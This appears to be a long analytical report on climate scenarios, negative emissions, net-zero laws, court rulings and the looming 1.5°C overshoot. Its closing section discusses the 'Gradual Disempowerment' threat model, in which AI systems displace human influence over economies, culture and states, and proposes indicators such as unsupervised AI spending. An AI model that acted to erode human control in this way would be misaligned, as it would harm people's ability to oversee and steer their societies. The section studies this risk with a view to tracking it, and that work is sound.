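At a discount rate of 5 per cent, removing a tonne in fifty years looks cheaper than any cut today that costs more than $17 a tonne. At 2 per cent, that threshold rises to $74. Johannes Emmerling and colleagues tested this in a full model in 2019. Lowering the rate from 5 to 2 per cent more than halved the overshoot of the carbon budget and more than doubled the initial carbon price. IMAGE and GCAM don't optimise over time in this way, but their users often enter a carbon price that rises every year, which also shifts effort into the future.

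A tight carbon budget strengthens the effect. When less CO2 can still be emitted, the last of the early cuts become more expensive, so it becomes more attractive to exceed the budget and remove the excess CO2 from the air later.

In *The trouble with negative emissions*, Anderson and Peters (2016) point out that these models, like DICE, often assume perfect foresight. A real planner would have to allow for the chance that BECCS never works at scale. A model with perfect foresight treats that chance as zero, so its plan includes no extra early cuts in case BECCS fails.

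### What the scenarios assumed and what exists

In many of the 76 scenarios that Anderson and Peters examined, the removals were about as large as the whole remaining carbon budget, which they put at 600 to 1,200 billion tonnes. The crops for BECCS would typically cover one to two times the area of India and could supply energy equal to up to half the world's total consumption. In many scenarios, BECCS spread on a large scale as early as 2030, though only one large demonstration plant existed when Anderson and Peters wrote.

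By 2025 there were three BECCS plants, all in the United States. *Current levels of CDR* (Smith, Grassi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that they removed 0.51 million tonnes of CO2 that year, down from 0.61 million in 2023. The plant in Illinois had stopped injecting CO2 for almost a year after its operator found fluid moving in the underground reservoir. The world now emits as much CO2 in about six and a half minutes as BECCS removes in a year.

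Edwards, Geden and colleagues (2026), in *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal*, estimate that people remove 2.2 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, 99.9 per cent of it by conventional methods, almost entirely planting and regrowing forests. Newer methods, including BECCS, biochar (charcoal added to soil) and machines that filter CO2 from the air, remove about 2 million tonnes a year. In the most ambitious scenarios of Gidden and colleagues, the median for these newer methods is 3.5 billion tonnes in 2050, about 1,700 times as much.

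Whether that is possible depends on how long fast growth can last. Smith and colleagues report average growth of 36 per cent a year from 2020 to 2025. At that rate, the newer methods would reach over 4 billion tonnes by 2050. But most of that growth came early. Between 2023 and 2025 the total rose from 1.4 to 2.0 million tonnes, or about 21 per cent a year. At that pace it would reach little more than 0.2 billion tonnes by 2050. Companies have also achieved only a fifth of the increase they planned in recent years. Most methods could cost more than $200 a tonne, far above carbon prices, so the low figure is the better guide until somebody pays for much more removal.

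### The argument over negative emissions

Fuss, Canadell and colleagues, in *Betting on negative emissions*, were among the first to question whether BECCS was credible on such a scale. Geden (2015), in *Climate advisers must maintain integrity*, went further and accused advisers of changing their assumptions to suit politicians. In 2007 the IPCC had said that emissions must peak by 2015 to keep warming within 2°C. Its next report included paths to the same limit in which emissions in 2030 were higher than when that report was written. Economists had once thought that the world couldn't cut emissions by more than 3 per cent a year, but now they assumed 6 per cent. Above all, they had added removals, which let people build up a "carbon debt" and repay it later. This sometimes doubled the amount that people could emit before repayment began.

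Geden thought researchers felt they had to be pragmatic or be ignored. Governments could hear that 2°C was still within reach after twenty years of rising emissions, and ignore the caveats. He called the result "policy-based evidence-making".

Some of the change has a more innocent explanation. Once emissions had failed to peak by 2015, modellers who were still asked how to stay below 2°C needed a different answer, and carbon removal is a real option. Geden's complaint is strongest when it concerns presentation, because a target that had become much harder to meet still looked feasible to anyone who read only the headline.

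Anderson and Peters called reliance on negative emissions "an unjust and high-stakes gamble". If governments cut emissions less now because they expect to remove CO2 later, and the removal fails, the world will be left with the higher temperature. Poor communities that emitted little would suffer most. They still wanted removal technologies to be researched and perhaps deployed, but they wanted governments to plan their cuts as though removal would not work at scale.

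Klaus Lackner, a pioneer of capturing CO2 from the air, and other scientists objected in a letter that appears in Geoengineering Monitor's *Responses to: The Trouble with Negative Emissions* (2016). They saw no evidence that faith in future removal had made any country delay. They argued that countries delay because each hopes others will do the work, and that ruling out removal wouldn't change that. They compared removal to a life-preserver, which is worth throwing even though it may not save a drowning person. Anderson and Peters answered that relying on removal is more like letting someone jump into a torrent because a rescue device may exist one day. They also pointed out that scenarios without negative emissions involve burning much less fossil fuel.

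That last point is true, but it only shows that removal replaces emissions cuts inside a model. It doesn't show that ministers cut less because of it, and on that question Lackner and his co-signatories had the stronger argument. But their life-preserver analogy is an argument for developing the technology, which Anderson and Peters also supported. It doesn't answer the advice to plan without the technology, which looks sound given how little BECCS the world has built since 2016.

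The modellers van Vuuren, Hof and colleagues replied in *Open discussion of negative emissions is urgently needed* (2017). They agreed that investment in removal was small and that its large-scale use raised concerns. But they warned that without explicit decisions soon, the Paris targets would leave no choice about removal. So a government that wants to avoid the removals in the scenarios has to cut emissions faster, because rejecting a scenario doesn't change the carbon budget.

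### Designs that limit the overshoot

In 2019 Joeri Rogelj and other modellers proposed setting the target as the highest temperature the world may reach, and whether it then stays steady or slowly declines, instead of as a budget for the whole century. In the earlier example, the plan that emits 1,000 billion tonnes would break the limit once emissions passed 600 billion, whatever people removed later. The modeller therefore has to choose the overshoot openly instead of letting the discount rate determine it unnoticed.

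The newest scenarios include a pair that shows what this choice involves. Very Low and Low-to-Negative both aim for 1.5°C at the end of the century, but Very Low keeps the overshoot as small as the designers thought plausible, while Low-to-Negative starts its rapid cuts later. By Hausfather's figures they look almost alike on paper:

| | Very Low | Low-to-Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Net CO2 emissions, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | 310 | 384 |
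| Warming in 2100 | 1.6°C | 1.7°C |
| CO2 removed by 2150 (billion tonnes) | 655 | 2,360 |

The difference is in the last row, and comparing only temperatures in 2100 would not reveal it. Low-to-Negative removes more than three and a half times as much CO2, equal to nearly sixty years of today's emissions. It stores about 1,750 billion tonnes of that CO2 underground, which exceeds the prudent limit of 1,460 billion tonnes estimated in one recent study.

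Gidden and colleagues used their common instructions to measure the effect of delay. If countries follow their current pledges until 2035 and only then do their utmost, warming peaks about 0.15°C higher than if they do so immediately. The median amount they would have to remove in 2100 also rises, from 15.3 billion tonnes a year to 23.6 billion.

These designs still need removal, even Very Low, which has about a 90 per cent chance of passing 1.5°C before temperatures fall. But removal now plays a smaller part on the way to net zero. In the most ambitious scenarios of Gidden and colleagues, cuts in emissions supply about 84 per cent of the effort to reach net zero and removal supplies the other 16 per cent. Geden wanted advisers to say plainly that the target was slipping away, and the modellers have come round to doing so. Van Vuuren and colleagues write that some overshoot of 1.5°C now "seems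 unavoidable".

### Solar power was cheaper than the models expected

Rupert Way and colleagues at Oxford compared 2,905 projections of solar power costs from integrated assessment models with actual costs between 2010 and 2020. On average, the modellers had expected costs to fall by 2.6 per cent a year, and none had expected more than 6 per cent, but they fell by 15 per cent a year. An installation that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost about $77 in 2020 at the average projected rate, but it actually cost about $20.

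When a model's inputs overstate the cost of solar power, its cheapest plan contains less solar and more of its competitors, including fossil fuels with carbon capture, nuclear power and BECCS. Modellers were also too optimistic about carbon capture, which, according to Anderson and Peters, had struggled through two decades of research and pilot plants. Both errors made removing carbon later look better relative to cutting emissions early.

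Part of the defence is that a model's results are only as current as its inputs, and teams have since lowered the solar costs they assume. Modellers also had reasons to limit solar power, because the sun doesn't always shine and a grid with a lot of it needs storage or backup. CICERO's commentary adds that cheap renewables don't cut emissions unless somebody closes coal and gas plants that still work. These are fair points about how much solar power a grid can use, but model results can also fall in a narrow range because all the modellers made the same mistake, and the defence doesn't explain why none of almost 3,000 projections had solar costs falling even half as fast as they did.

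### Who makes the cuts

Suppose a rich country can avoid a tonne of CO2 for $100 and a poor one can do it for $40. The cheapest plan for the world cuts emissions in the poor country first, but the model doesn't show who pays for those cuts. If the rich country paid the poor one between $40 and $100 for the tonne, both would be better off, but governments have never arranged payments on the scale such a plan would need.

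Poor countries in the scenarios also tend to stay poor. Incomes come from the storyline, and searching for the lowest cost doesn't even them out. Jason Hickel and Aljoša Slameršak found in 2022 that, on average, energy use per person in existing scenarios remained 2.3 times as high in the global North as in the global South. Tejal Kanitkar and colleagues found similar gaps in income and energy use lasting to 2050 in the scenarios from the latest IPCC report. A government in Africa or South Asia could reasonably question using such a plan as a guide.

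Van Vuuren and colleagues accept that these concerns are "very important" but left them out of the new scenarios because the scenarios exist to drive climate models. CO2 mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne from India warms the world as much as a tonne from Germany. They did make carbon prices higher in rich countries for the first decades, but because this resembles what countries are doing now, not because it is fair. They urge other researchers to combine the same climate results with fairer assumptions about development.

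This is a good answer for a climate scientist who needs only the global total, but it doesn't help a finance minister who looks up the national or regional figures from the same run, because those figures reflect the inequality. None of the seven new scenarios was designed to show a fair division of the work.

### Whether scenarios make some futures look natural

Silke Beck and Martin Mahony, who study the politics of climate science, argued more broadly in 2017 and 2018 that pathways have a "world-making" power. Modellers added BECCS because their models couldn't meet the target without it. The IPCC then reported pathways that relied heavily on BECCS, and a technology that hardly existed became a normal part of the discussion. Futures that the models represented badly, such as one in which rich people consume much less, got less attention, though no government had considered and rejected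 them. On this view the IPCC can't call its pathways a neutral map, because they influence which futures people pursue.

Companies, governments and campaigners widely repeat that the world must durably remove about 10 billion tonnes of CO2 a year by 2050. In *How carbon dioxide removal lost its way*, Neumann (2026) traced this claim through some 50 sources to the IPCC's collections of scenarios. In those scenarios, the amount of removal depended on how fast emissions fell in the near term, not on the temperature target. When modellers relaxed the target, the scenarios kept the removals and allowed more emissions. The 10 billion tonnes therefore came from one set of assumptions about early cuts, but people quoted it as though the climate required it.

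The usual reply, which Gidden and colleagues also give, is that scenarios explore possibilities and aren't predictions. The new designs also widen the choice. For example, the Very Low scenario includes lower energy demand and a shift to diets with less meat. Van Vuuren and colleagues put their plans through several rounds of review, with an advisory group of more than 80 people. This makes the assumptions easier to challenge, but it doesn't stop readers from treating a median as a requirement.

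Beck and Mahony seem right that the pathways changed what people believed, but it is less clear that they changed what people did. If pathways could bring about the futures they describe, the world would have more than three small BECCS plants. The pathways gave governments a reason to think the target was still possible, which was much easier than building the technology.

### The end of the highest case

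RCP8.5, a scenario with very high emissions published in 2011, shaped expectations for more than a decade. Researchers followed it with a similar scenario, SSP5-8.5. Both were worst cases in which coal use grew through the century, but many studies used them as "business as usual", the future to expect if governments did nothing more.

Van Vuuren and colleagues now call those emission levels implausible, because of cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emission trends. Their replacement, High, assumes that governments abandon existing climate policies and the fall in renewable costs stalls. Even so, it comes out far lower:

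| | SSP5-8.5 | High |
|---|---|---|
| CO2 emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes a year) | 126 | 55 |
| Total CO2, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | 7,600 | 3,820 |
| Warming in 2100 | 4.7°C | 3.3°C |

*On the death of RCP8.5*, by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, quotes the US president's response that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were wrong. But RCP8.5 was never a forecast, and the mistake was presenting it as the default. Hausfather estimates that today's policies lead to about 1.7°C less warming than SSP5-8.5, and that only about 0.7°C of the difference comes from real progress on emissions. The other degree of warming was never likely to happen, so some of the good news is a correction of how researchers had described the future.

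The lowest scenario now allows more emissions than before. The old one, SSP1-1.9, assumed rapid cuts from 2020 and allowed about 110 billion tonnes from 2024 to 2100. The new one, Very Low, allows 310 billion because those cuts didn't happen. There is also no longer a scenario without any climate policy. The middle scenario, Medium, keeps 2025 policies in place and reaches 2.9°C in 2100.

The new set also corrects some technical faults. The old scenarios used real emissions only up to 2015, so part of the period they projected had already passed when the IPCC published its 2021 report. The new ones match observations up to 2023 and run to at least 2150. Most climate models will also now calculate how much of the emitted CO2 stays in the air, instead of using concentrations set in advance, so the projected temperatures will reflect uncertainty about how much CO2 the oceans and land absorb.

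Van Vuuren and colleagues decline to say how likely any of the seven scenarios is, because probabilities would require judgements that researchers don't share. They describe plausibility itself as subjective and say the real future may fall outside their range. The scenarios no longer include the worst case, but warming could still be severe if the climate responds more strongly than the middle estimate. WCRP's *cmip7 scenarios explainer*, from the international programme that coordinates the climate models, notes that warming in High could still exceed 4°C by 2100. In Medium, the chance of exceeding 4°C rises from about 3 per cent by 2100 to about 25 per cent by 2150.

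## What the numbers did to climate policy

Researchers expect less warming by 2100 than they did when governments adopted the Paris Agreement. Crediting the temperature limits for this would require evidence that the numbers changed what governments did. The most direct evidence comes from national laws and court rulings, in which legislators and judges turned a limit, a budget or a pathway into a duty.

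### Net zero in national law

In 2018 the IPCC reported that global CO2 emissions reach net zero around 2050 in pathways that limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. The British government asked its official advisers, the Climate Change Committee, what this meant for Britain. In June 2019 the government raised the country's legal target for cutting greenhouse gases by 2050 from 80 per cent to 100 per cent. France and New Zealand also legislated for net zero that year, and the European Union followed in 2021.

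The change from 80 to 100 per cent was larger than it looks, because no industry could still hope to be covered by the 20 per cent of emissions that the old target allowed. Under net zero, steelmakers, airlines and farmers all have to stop emitting or find someone to remove what they emit.

The 2050 date is harder to justify for a single country, because the IPCC gave it for the whole world. India plans to reach net zero in 2070, so other countries would have to reach it before 2050 for the world to meet that date. Most rich countries adopted the global date as their own.

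New Zealand's legislators copied a range of model results almost directly into law. They required methane from livestock and waste to fall by 24 to 47 per cent by 2050, the same range the IPCC had given for farm methane in its 1.5°C pathways. That range covered the middle half of a set of global scenarios and was not designed to show what New Zealand should do. In 2025 the government decided to lower the target to 14 to 24 per cent, on the principle that methane should cause no more warming than it did in 2017.

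A numerical target in law also lets outsiders measure how far a government's policies fall short, which they could not do with a vaguer goal. In 2022 the High Court in London found Britain's net-zero strategy unlawful after environmental groups sued. Officials had not told the minister that the policies they could quantify would deliver only about 95 per cent of the cuts the law required for the mid-2030s.

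But a law with a distant deadline is easy to pass. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), by researchers who monitor governments' promises, projects warming of 2.7°C in 2100 under current policies. If governments kept every promise they have announced, including net zero, the figure would be 1.9°C, but they have not yet adopted the policies needed for that 0.8°C reduction.

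### What judges did with the numbers

Urgenda, an environmental foundation, sued the Dutch government for doing too little about climate change. In December 2019 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands upheld an order requiring the state to cut emissions by at least 25 per cent from the 1990 level by the end of 2020. The government had once planned a 30 per cent cut, but had later adopted the European Union's collective target of 20 per cent.

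The court's 25 per cent figure came from the IPCC's 2007 report. In scenarios that roughly matched the 2°C limit, industrialised countries as a group cut their emissions to 25 to 40 per cent below 1990 levels by 2020. The judges took the bottom of that range as the minimum cut the state had to make to protect its residents' rights to life and to private and family life. Without a figure, the court could hardly have done more than tell the government to cut emissions further. Dutch emissions in 2020 were just over 25 per cent below the 1990 level, partly because of the pandemic.

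The range depended on modellers' assumptions about how rich and poor countries would share the effort, which is a question of fairness. People easily forget this once the number is in use. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from that November's climate conference, says the IPCC indicated that developed countries "must" make these cuts, although the IPCC had only described what happened in certain scenarios.

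The German government's environmental advisers calculated a national carbon budget of 6.7 billion tonnes of CO2 from 2020 onwards. This was Germany's share, by population, of a global budget that gave a two-in-three chance of keeping warming below 1.75°C. Germany's 2019 climate law required a 55 per cent cut in emissions by 2030 but set no yearly limits after that. Under this law, the country would use up most of its budget by 2030.

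The Federal Constitutional Court decided in March 2021 that the estimate was too uncertain to prove the 2030 target itself unlawful, but good enough to show that the law left most of the burden to people living after 2030, who might have to accept drastic limits on their freedom. The court ordered the legislature to say how emissions would fall after 2030. Within months the legislature had also raised the 2030 target to 65 per cent and moved the deadline for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

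The budget let the judges compare the burden on two generations, which a temperature limit alone would not have allowed. It also brought the advisers' idea of fairness into the case, because they had divided the global budget by population. Germany had about 1 per cent of the world's people and 2 per cent of its CO2 emissions, so dividing by current emissions would have given it almost twice as much.

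In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of older Swiss women who argued that their government was failing to protect them from heatwaves. The court faulted the government for never having worked out, through a carbon budget or some equivalent, how much the country could still emit, but it did not set a budget or percentage itself. The government had argued that there was no established method for calculating a national budget, but the judges did not accept this as a reason for having no figure. Under the ruling, a state has to produce a number and be able to defend it. The Swiss parliament responded by declaring that the country was already doing enough.

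In an advisory opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, concluded that governments had made 1.5°C the primary goal of the Paris Agreement through their decisions at later conferences. Each government still writes its own climate pledge, known as a nationally determined contribution, but the court held that a pledge has to reflect the country's highest possible ambition and that all the pledges together have to be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The opinion is not binding, though lawyers can cite it in national courts.

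So judges could measure a government against the numbers when they might otherwise have left the matter to politicians. But every court needed another figure to turn a temperature goal into one country's duty, and each of those figures included a choice about how much each country should do.

### How much credit the targets deserve

How far projected warming has fallen since 2015 depends on which figures one compares. EconoTimes' *UNEP Says the World Can No Longer Avoid a 1.5°C Warming Overshoot* (2026) reports that the policies in force in 2015 pointed to about 3.6°C by 2100. PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025), which summarizes that year's UN Environment Programme (UNEP) report, says projections have fallen from 3–3.5°C at the time of Paris. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) gives the figures from UNEP's October 2026 report.

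| Source of the comparison | Around 2015 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate Action Tracker | 3.6°C under the policies of the time | 2.7°C under current policies |
| UNEP | 3–3.5°C | 2.8°C under current policies, 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges |
| Draft conference text | more than 4°C "according to some projections" | about 2.6°C if countries carry out their plans |

The first row, which shows a fall of 0.9°C, is the fairest comparison because both figures assume that governments do only what they are already doing. The governments' draft, which states that the Paris Agreement "is working", gets a larger fall by comparing some of the most pessimistic old projections with a future in which every country does what it has planned.

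Small changes in these figures mean little. UNEP's projection of warming if countries keep their pledges fell from 2.6–2.8°C in 2024 to 2.3–2.5°C in 2025, then rose to 2.6°C in 2026. A change in method accounted for 0.1°C of the fall in 2025.

Even the fall of 0.9°C can't simply be credited to the targets, because clean energy became cheap over the same period. UNEP's 2026 summary, reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), notes that solar and wind power grew faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. A utility that builds a solar farm because it is cheaper than a coal plant would build it even if its government ignored the 2°C limit.

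The two causes are hard to separate, because climate policy helped to make solar power cheap. Germany began paying generous prices for solar electricity in 2000. European ministers had adopted the 2°C limit in 1996, and the rest of the world adopted it in 2010. Germany's payments created a market that Chinese manufacturers supplied at ever lower cost. But Germany also wanted new industries and China wanted exports, so much of this would probably have happened with a different or vaguer climate goal.

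The evidence that policies cut emissions is stronger than the evidence that targets produced the policies. UNEP reviewed more than 220 evaluations of climate policies and, according to EconoTimes, found that electricity policies had cut emissions by 9 per cent. Growth in global emissions has also slowed, from 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 per cent a year since. Over the past decade, emissions fell by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes in 63 countries and rose by a total of 7.2 billion tonnes in 124 others.

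The timing is also evidence against targets being the main cause. Most net-zero laws and pledges date from 2019 to 2021, so if targets were the main cause, projections should have improved fastest after that. But Climate Action Tracker finds that progress has stalled for five years, with projected warming under current policies staying at 2.6 or 2.7°C. It may be too early to judge laws with 2050 deadlines, and the same researchers think global emissions could be close to their peak. On the present evidence, the targets probably made some difference, especially in Europe, but cheap technology better explains most of the fall.

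### Victor, Kennel and the planet's vital signs

In October 2014, a year before the Paris Agreement, the political scientist David Victor and the astrophysicist Charles Kennel, who once ran NASA's Earth science programme, called in *Nature* for governments to drop the 2°C limit. They argued that the limit was practically out of reach, and that politicians could endorse it without doing much because it was so remote from anything a government controls. A minister can close a coal plant, but the world's temperature depends on what every other country does over decades and on how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases.

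They proposed a set of "vital signs" instead, including the heat stored in the oceans, temperatures near the poles, the concentration of greenhouse gases and a measure of extreme events.

Pidcock (2014) interviewed climate scientists for *Scientists weigh in on 2C target for curbing global warming*. Most accepted that one temperature can't capture every danger, but they wanted to keep the 2C limit. Gabi Hegerl pointed out that many of the alternative indicators, including Arctic warming, follow global temperature anyway. Reto Knutti thought negotiating over many indicators would be "the perfect recipe" for further delay. Joeri Rogelj objected that new indicators would not give the world any more time.

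Stefan Rahmstorf, a climate scientist at Potsdam, wrote the sharpest replies. He argued that governments have to agree on a single indicator that covers many risks, and that scientists can then work out which emissions are compatible with it. He thought meeting the 2°C target was affordable, since the IPCC's central estimate was that it would slow economic growth by only 0.06 percentage points a year. He also warned that attacking the one thing governments had agreed on could sabotage the Paris talks. Later he wrote a fictional news story set in 2027, in which world leaders celebrate agreeing, after twelve years of negotiation, to limit the heat in the oceans to 10²⁴ joules.

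Victor answered his critics in The New York Times (2014). He said he knew of no complex policy area that people manage with a single indicator. Central banks look at many when they set interest rates, and the UN's Millennium Development Goals, on poverty and health, had many too. He concluded from those goals that indicators work when they respond within a few years to what people do. The 0.06 figure, he said, came from only 14 model runs, which assumed that all countries would cooperate almost at once and that every technology would be available. More realistic assumptions could as much as triple the cost. He also denied wanting to delay anything, and said he and Kennel had asked only that Paris begin work on new indicators alongside the talks on emissions and money.

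Victor was right about the cost estimate and about what makes an indicator useful, but several of the vital signs fail his own test. No government can change ocean heat within a few years, for example, and it would keep rising for centuries after the surface had stopped warming. Victor defended the mixture by arguing that some goals should measure harm and others what people do. He and Kennel had also emphasized a pause in surface warming since 1998, but record heat within two years weakened that argument.

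Both sides got part of what they wanted. The Paris Agreement kept a temperature limit but let each country decide its own contribution, as Victor had long recommended. Governments have since added goals for things they control more directly. At the 2026 conference in Antalya, about 80 countries agreed to aim to get 35 per cent of the energy people use from electricity by 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). The court cases also support both positions. The common limit gave judges a starting point, but judges in the Netherlands and Germany could act on it only because somebody had translated it into a quantity that one government could control.

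### The "12 years" slogan

Victor and Kennel thought the number required too little of governments. Asayama worries more about how it affects people's thinking. He describes a chain of three metaphors, in which the temperature limit becomes a threshold of no return, then a budget that is running out, and then a deadline. At each step it gets harder to see the value judgement behind the limit, until the limit looks like a measurement.

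His main example comes from the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C, which contained two separate findings involving 2030. Warming would reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052, 12 to 34 years after the report, if it continued at the same rate. To limit warming to 1.5°C, CO2 emissions would have to fall by about 45 per cent between 2010 and 2030. Neither finding meant that anything would suddenly happen in 2030. Campaigners and journalists combined them into "we have only 12 years", and the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez spoke of the world ending in 12 years. In 2021 John Kerry, the US climate envoy, said there were nine years left. Climate scientists, including Myles Allen, objected, but the slogan had already spread widely.

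Asayama expects two kinds of harm from this. First, if time and CO2 are scarce, politics starts to look like the job of managing them efficiently, which experts can do faster than parliaments. Protesters then ask politicians to "follow the science", as if who should give up what were a scientific question. For the second harm, he draws on Mullainathan and Shafir's research on people who are short of money or time. Such people concentrate better on the urgent problem but neglect other things. For example, if a very poor country's oil is expensive to extract, a carbon budget that keeps the least efficient fuel in the ground would rule it out, even though the country may need the income more than anyone else.

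He is convincing about the slogan. Climate Action Tracker expects long-term warming to pass 1.5°C around 2030, so the campaigners got the date about right. But passing 1.5°C will not be the end of the world, and people who expected it to be may conclude that the scientists were wrong or that there is nothing left to do.

His broader claim, that scarcity crowds out politics, is weaker. He shows that the metaphors spread, but not that voters or governments thought more narrowly because of them. The Green New Deal, one of his own examples, suggests the opposite. He praises Ocasio-Cortez's plan to combine climate policy with jobs, housing and health care for widening the debate, and he acknowledges that it grew partly out of the urgency of the "12 years" slogan. The German judges also used a shrinking budget to raise the political question of what one generation owes the next.

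### Passing 1.5°C

It is awkward to pass a limit that people have treated as a point of no return. Long-term warming had not reached 1.5°C by late 2026, but UN officials had stopped describing a breach as avoidable. In November 2025, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called a temporary overshoot inevitable but "no reason to surrender", as quoted in IISD's *New NDCs narrow emissions gap but gap remains large* (2025). UNEP's October 2026 report is called *The point of return*, as Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) notes. The report concludes that the world can no longer limit warming to 1.5°C with an overshoot of less than 0.1°C.

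Some people now speak of the 1.5°C goal as lost. Health Policy Watch's headline, *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares*, implies little chance of returning to it. *Climate* (2026), a page on the report by the UN information office UNRIC, calls the goal "no longer viable" in its headline. The United States had already left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, for reasons unrelated to whether 1.5°C was still possible.

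UNEP still treats 1.5°C as a level to return to. In its new scenario, warming has a two-in-three chance of peaking at no more than 1.7–1.8°C and about an even chance of being back at 1.5°C by 2100. This would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of CO2 over the century, and UNEP calls the world's ability to manage that uncertain. UNEP regards the scenario as still in line with the Paris Agreement, whose wording allows this reading because it does not mention overshoot. Rogelj (2026), who had defended the 2°C limit against Victor and Kennel, summed up the new position in a thread on the report as a question of how far temperatures rise beyond 1.5°C, for how long, and how people can bring them back down.

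UNEP also redefined the emissions gap, the difference between what countries have pledged and what the goal requires. The gap in 2035 is 16 billion tonnes a year when measured against the new scenario, but would have been 25 billion against the old 1.5°C scenario, which assumed that cuts began in 2020. The change of scenario alone reduced the gap by more than a third. But emissions now have to fall faster, by 5.7 per cent a year until 2035, compared with 5.0 per cent a year from 2019 on the old path.

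Campaigners and the analysts close to them mostly want to keep the 1.5°C figure and set a stricter requirement for bringing warming back down after it passes that level. Climate Action Tracker has replaced its term "Paris-compatible" with "Paris-aligned", and now wants warming to peak at about 1.7°C in the 2040s and fall to around 1.2–1.3°C by 2100, well below 1.5°C. Climate Analytics' *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) criticised UNEP's separate report on overshoot, published in September 2026, for hardly mentioning the phase-out of fossil fuels.

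In the Antalya draft, governments expressed "deep concern" that peak warming would exceed 1.5°C, reaffirmed their resolve to pursue the goal, and promised to limit the size and length of any overshoot. They never adopted a final pact. The EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected the last version, which Carbon Brief reports lacked clear references to fossil fuels and climate finance.

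If governments stopped treating 1.5°C as the level to which warming should return, they would have to negotiate a new number. Low-lying island states would lose the limit they fought for, along with much of the force of the International Court of Justice's opinion. But nobody can show before 2100 that governments have failed to return to 1.5°C, and no minister now in office will have to answer for it then. The nearer steps in UNEP's scenario are a better test. They require global emissions to fall 45 per cent below the 2025 level by 2035, and countries' latest pledges would achieve 11 to 15 per cent.

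## What it would mean to measure disempowerment

Governments set their climate goal as a limit on global temperature, so anyone can see that they are about to miss 1.5°C and roughly by how much. Nobody has a comparable measure of the influence people have over their own societies. Anyone defining one would first have to explain what people stand to lose.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose this influence even if no AI system rebels and AI improves only gradually. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that treats its people too badly loses revenue, or finds that its police won't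 follow orders. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output, and about 60 per cent of output has gone to pay for labour for more than a century.

AI could remove much of this need. If AI systems did most work better and more cheaply, companies would hire fewer people, governments would tax AI profits instead of wages, and both would have less reason to care what people want. Each step could make sense to whoever takes it, because a company or an army that kept people in every job might lose to a rival that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. The comparison supports the claim that people lose influence when states need them less, but it doesn't show that this is inevitable. Norway has a great deal of oil and is still a democracy, probably because its institutions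 were already strong before it found oil.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people decide how to use 90 of them. It then grows tenfold, and people decide how to use 180 of the 1,000 units. They control twice as much as before, but their share has fallen from 90 to 18 per cent. Something similar could happen in culture and politics. Many Indigenous artists in North America have better tools and wider audiences than ever, yet their cultures are marginal in the states around them. Citizens might go on voting while politicians asked AI systems which laws to pass and what existing laws mean.

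Absolute disempowerment would be much harsher. AI-run businesses could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable in a rich economy, even if entertainment was almost free. Laws might become too complex for anyone to follow without AI, and officials might start treating human involvement as a source of error.

Ordinary statistics on poverty and hunger would show absolute disempowerment, though perhaps too late for people to do much about it. They could miss relative disempowerment completely, because incomes, health and public safety might all improve while it happened.

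### Objections to the thesis

New technology has been destroying jobs for two centuries and has usually left people better off. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could be different because earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to work that machines couldn't do. Someone using a calculator still has to know which sum to do. If an AI system can work that out too, people have less work to move on to. This argument assumes that AI will eventually match people at nearly all mental work.

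People might also notice what was happening and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies profiting from replacing people can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. People would then find it harder to resist as their reasons for resisting grew.

Governments could instead tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would keep people fed, but it would make citizens depend on the government for money, reversing the dependence on taxpayers that has helped to keep governments accountable. Kulveit and colleagues also don't think it would be enough for developers to make every AI system do what its user wants, since each company could use an obedient system to replace its staff.

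Pensioners are a harder case for the thesis. They do little paid work, yet many democracies treat them generously, largely because they vote. Formal rights can evidently protect people whose labour nobody needs. A defender of the thesis could reply that pensioners live in states that still depend on most of their other citizens, and that nobody knows how long voting rights would last in a state that needed almost no one. That is a fair reply, but it means the central claim is about a situation nobody has observed.

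### The proposed indicators

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking human influence separately in the economy, culture and the state:

| Area | Indicator | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of output | How much of national income pays for human work |
| Economy | AI's share of output | Income that AI systems generate, counted apart from labour and capital |
| Economy | Major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | How often companies leave important choices to AI systems |
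| Economy | Unsupervised AI spending | Money that AI systems spend without human oversight |
| Economy | Wealth in AI-heavy and human-centred industries | Where wealth accumulates |
| Culture | Widely consumed content made mainly by AI | Who makes what people read, watch and hear |
| Culture | Relationships between people and AI | How common and how deep they are |
| Culture | Tests of emotional influence and persuasion | How strongly AI systems could sway people |
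| State | Complexity of legislation | Roughly, whether people can still understand the law |
| State | AI's role in courts, policymaking and security | How much of the state's work AI systems do |
| State | Effectiveness of democratic mechanisms | Whether voting and similar means still change outcomes |

They also want to track how changes in one area affect the others, for instance through the use of AI in lobbying. They do not say at what level any of these indicators should cause alarm.

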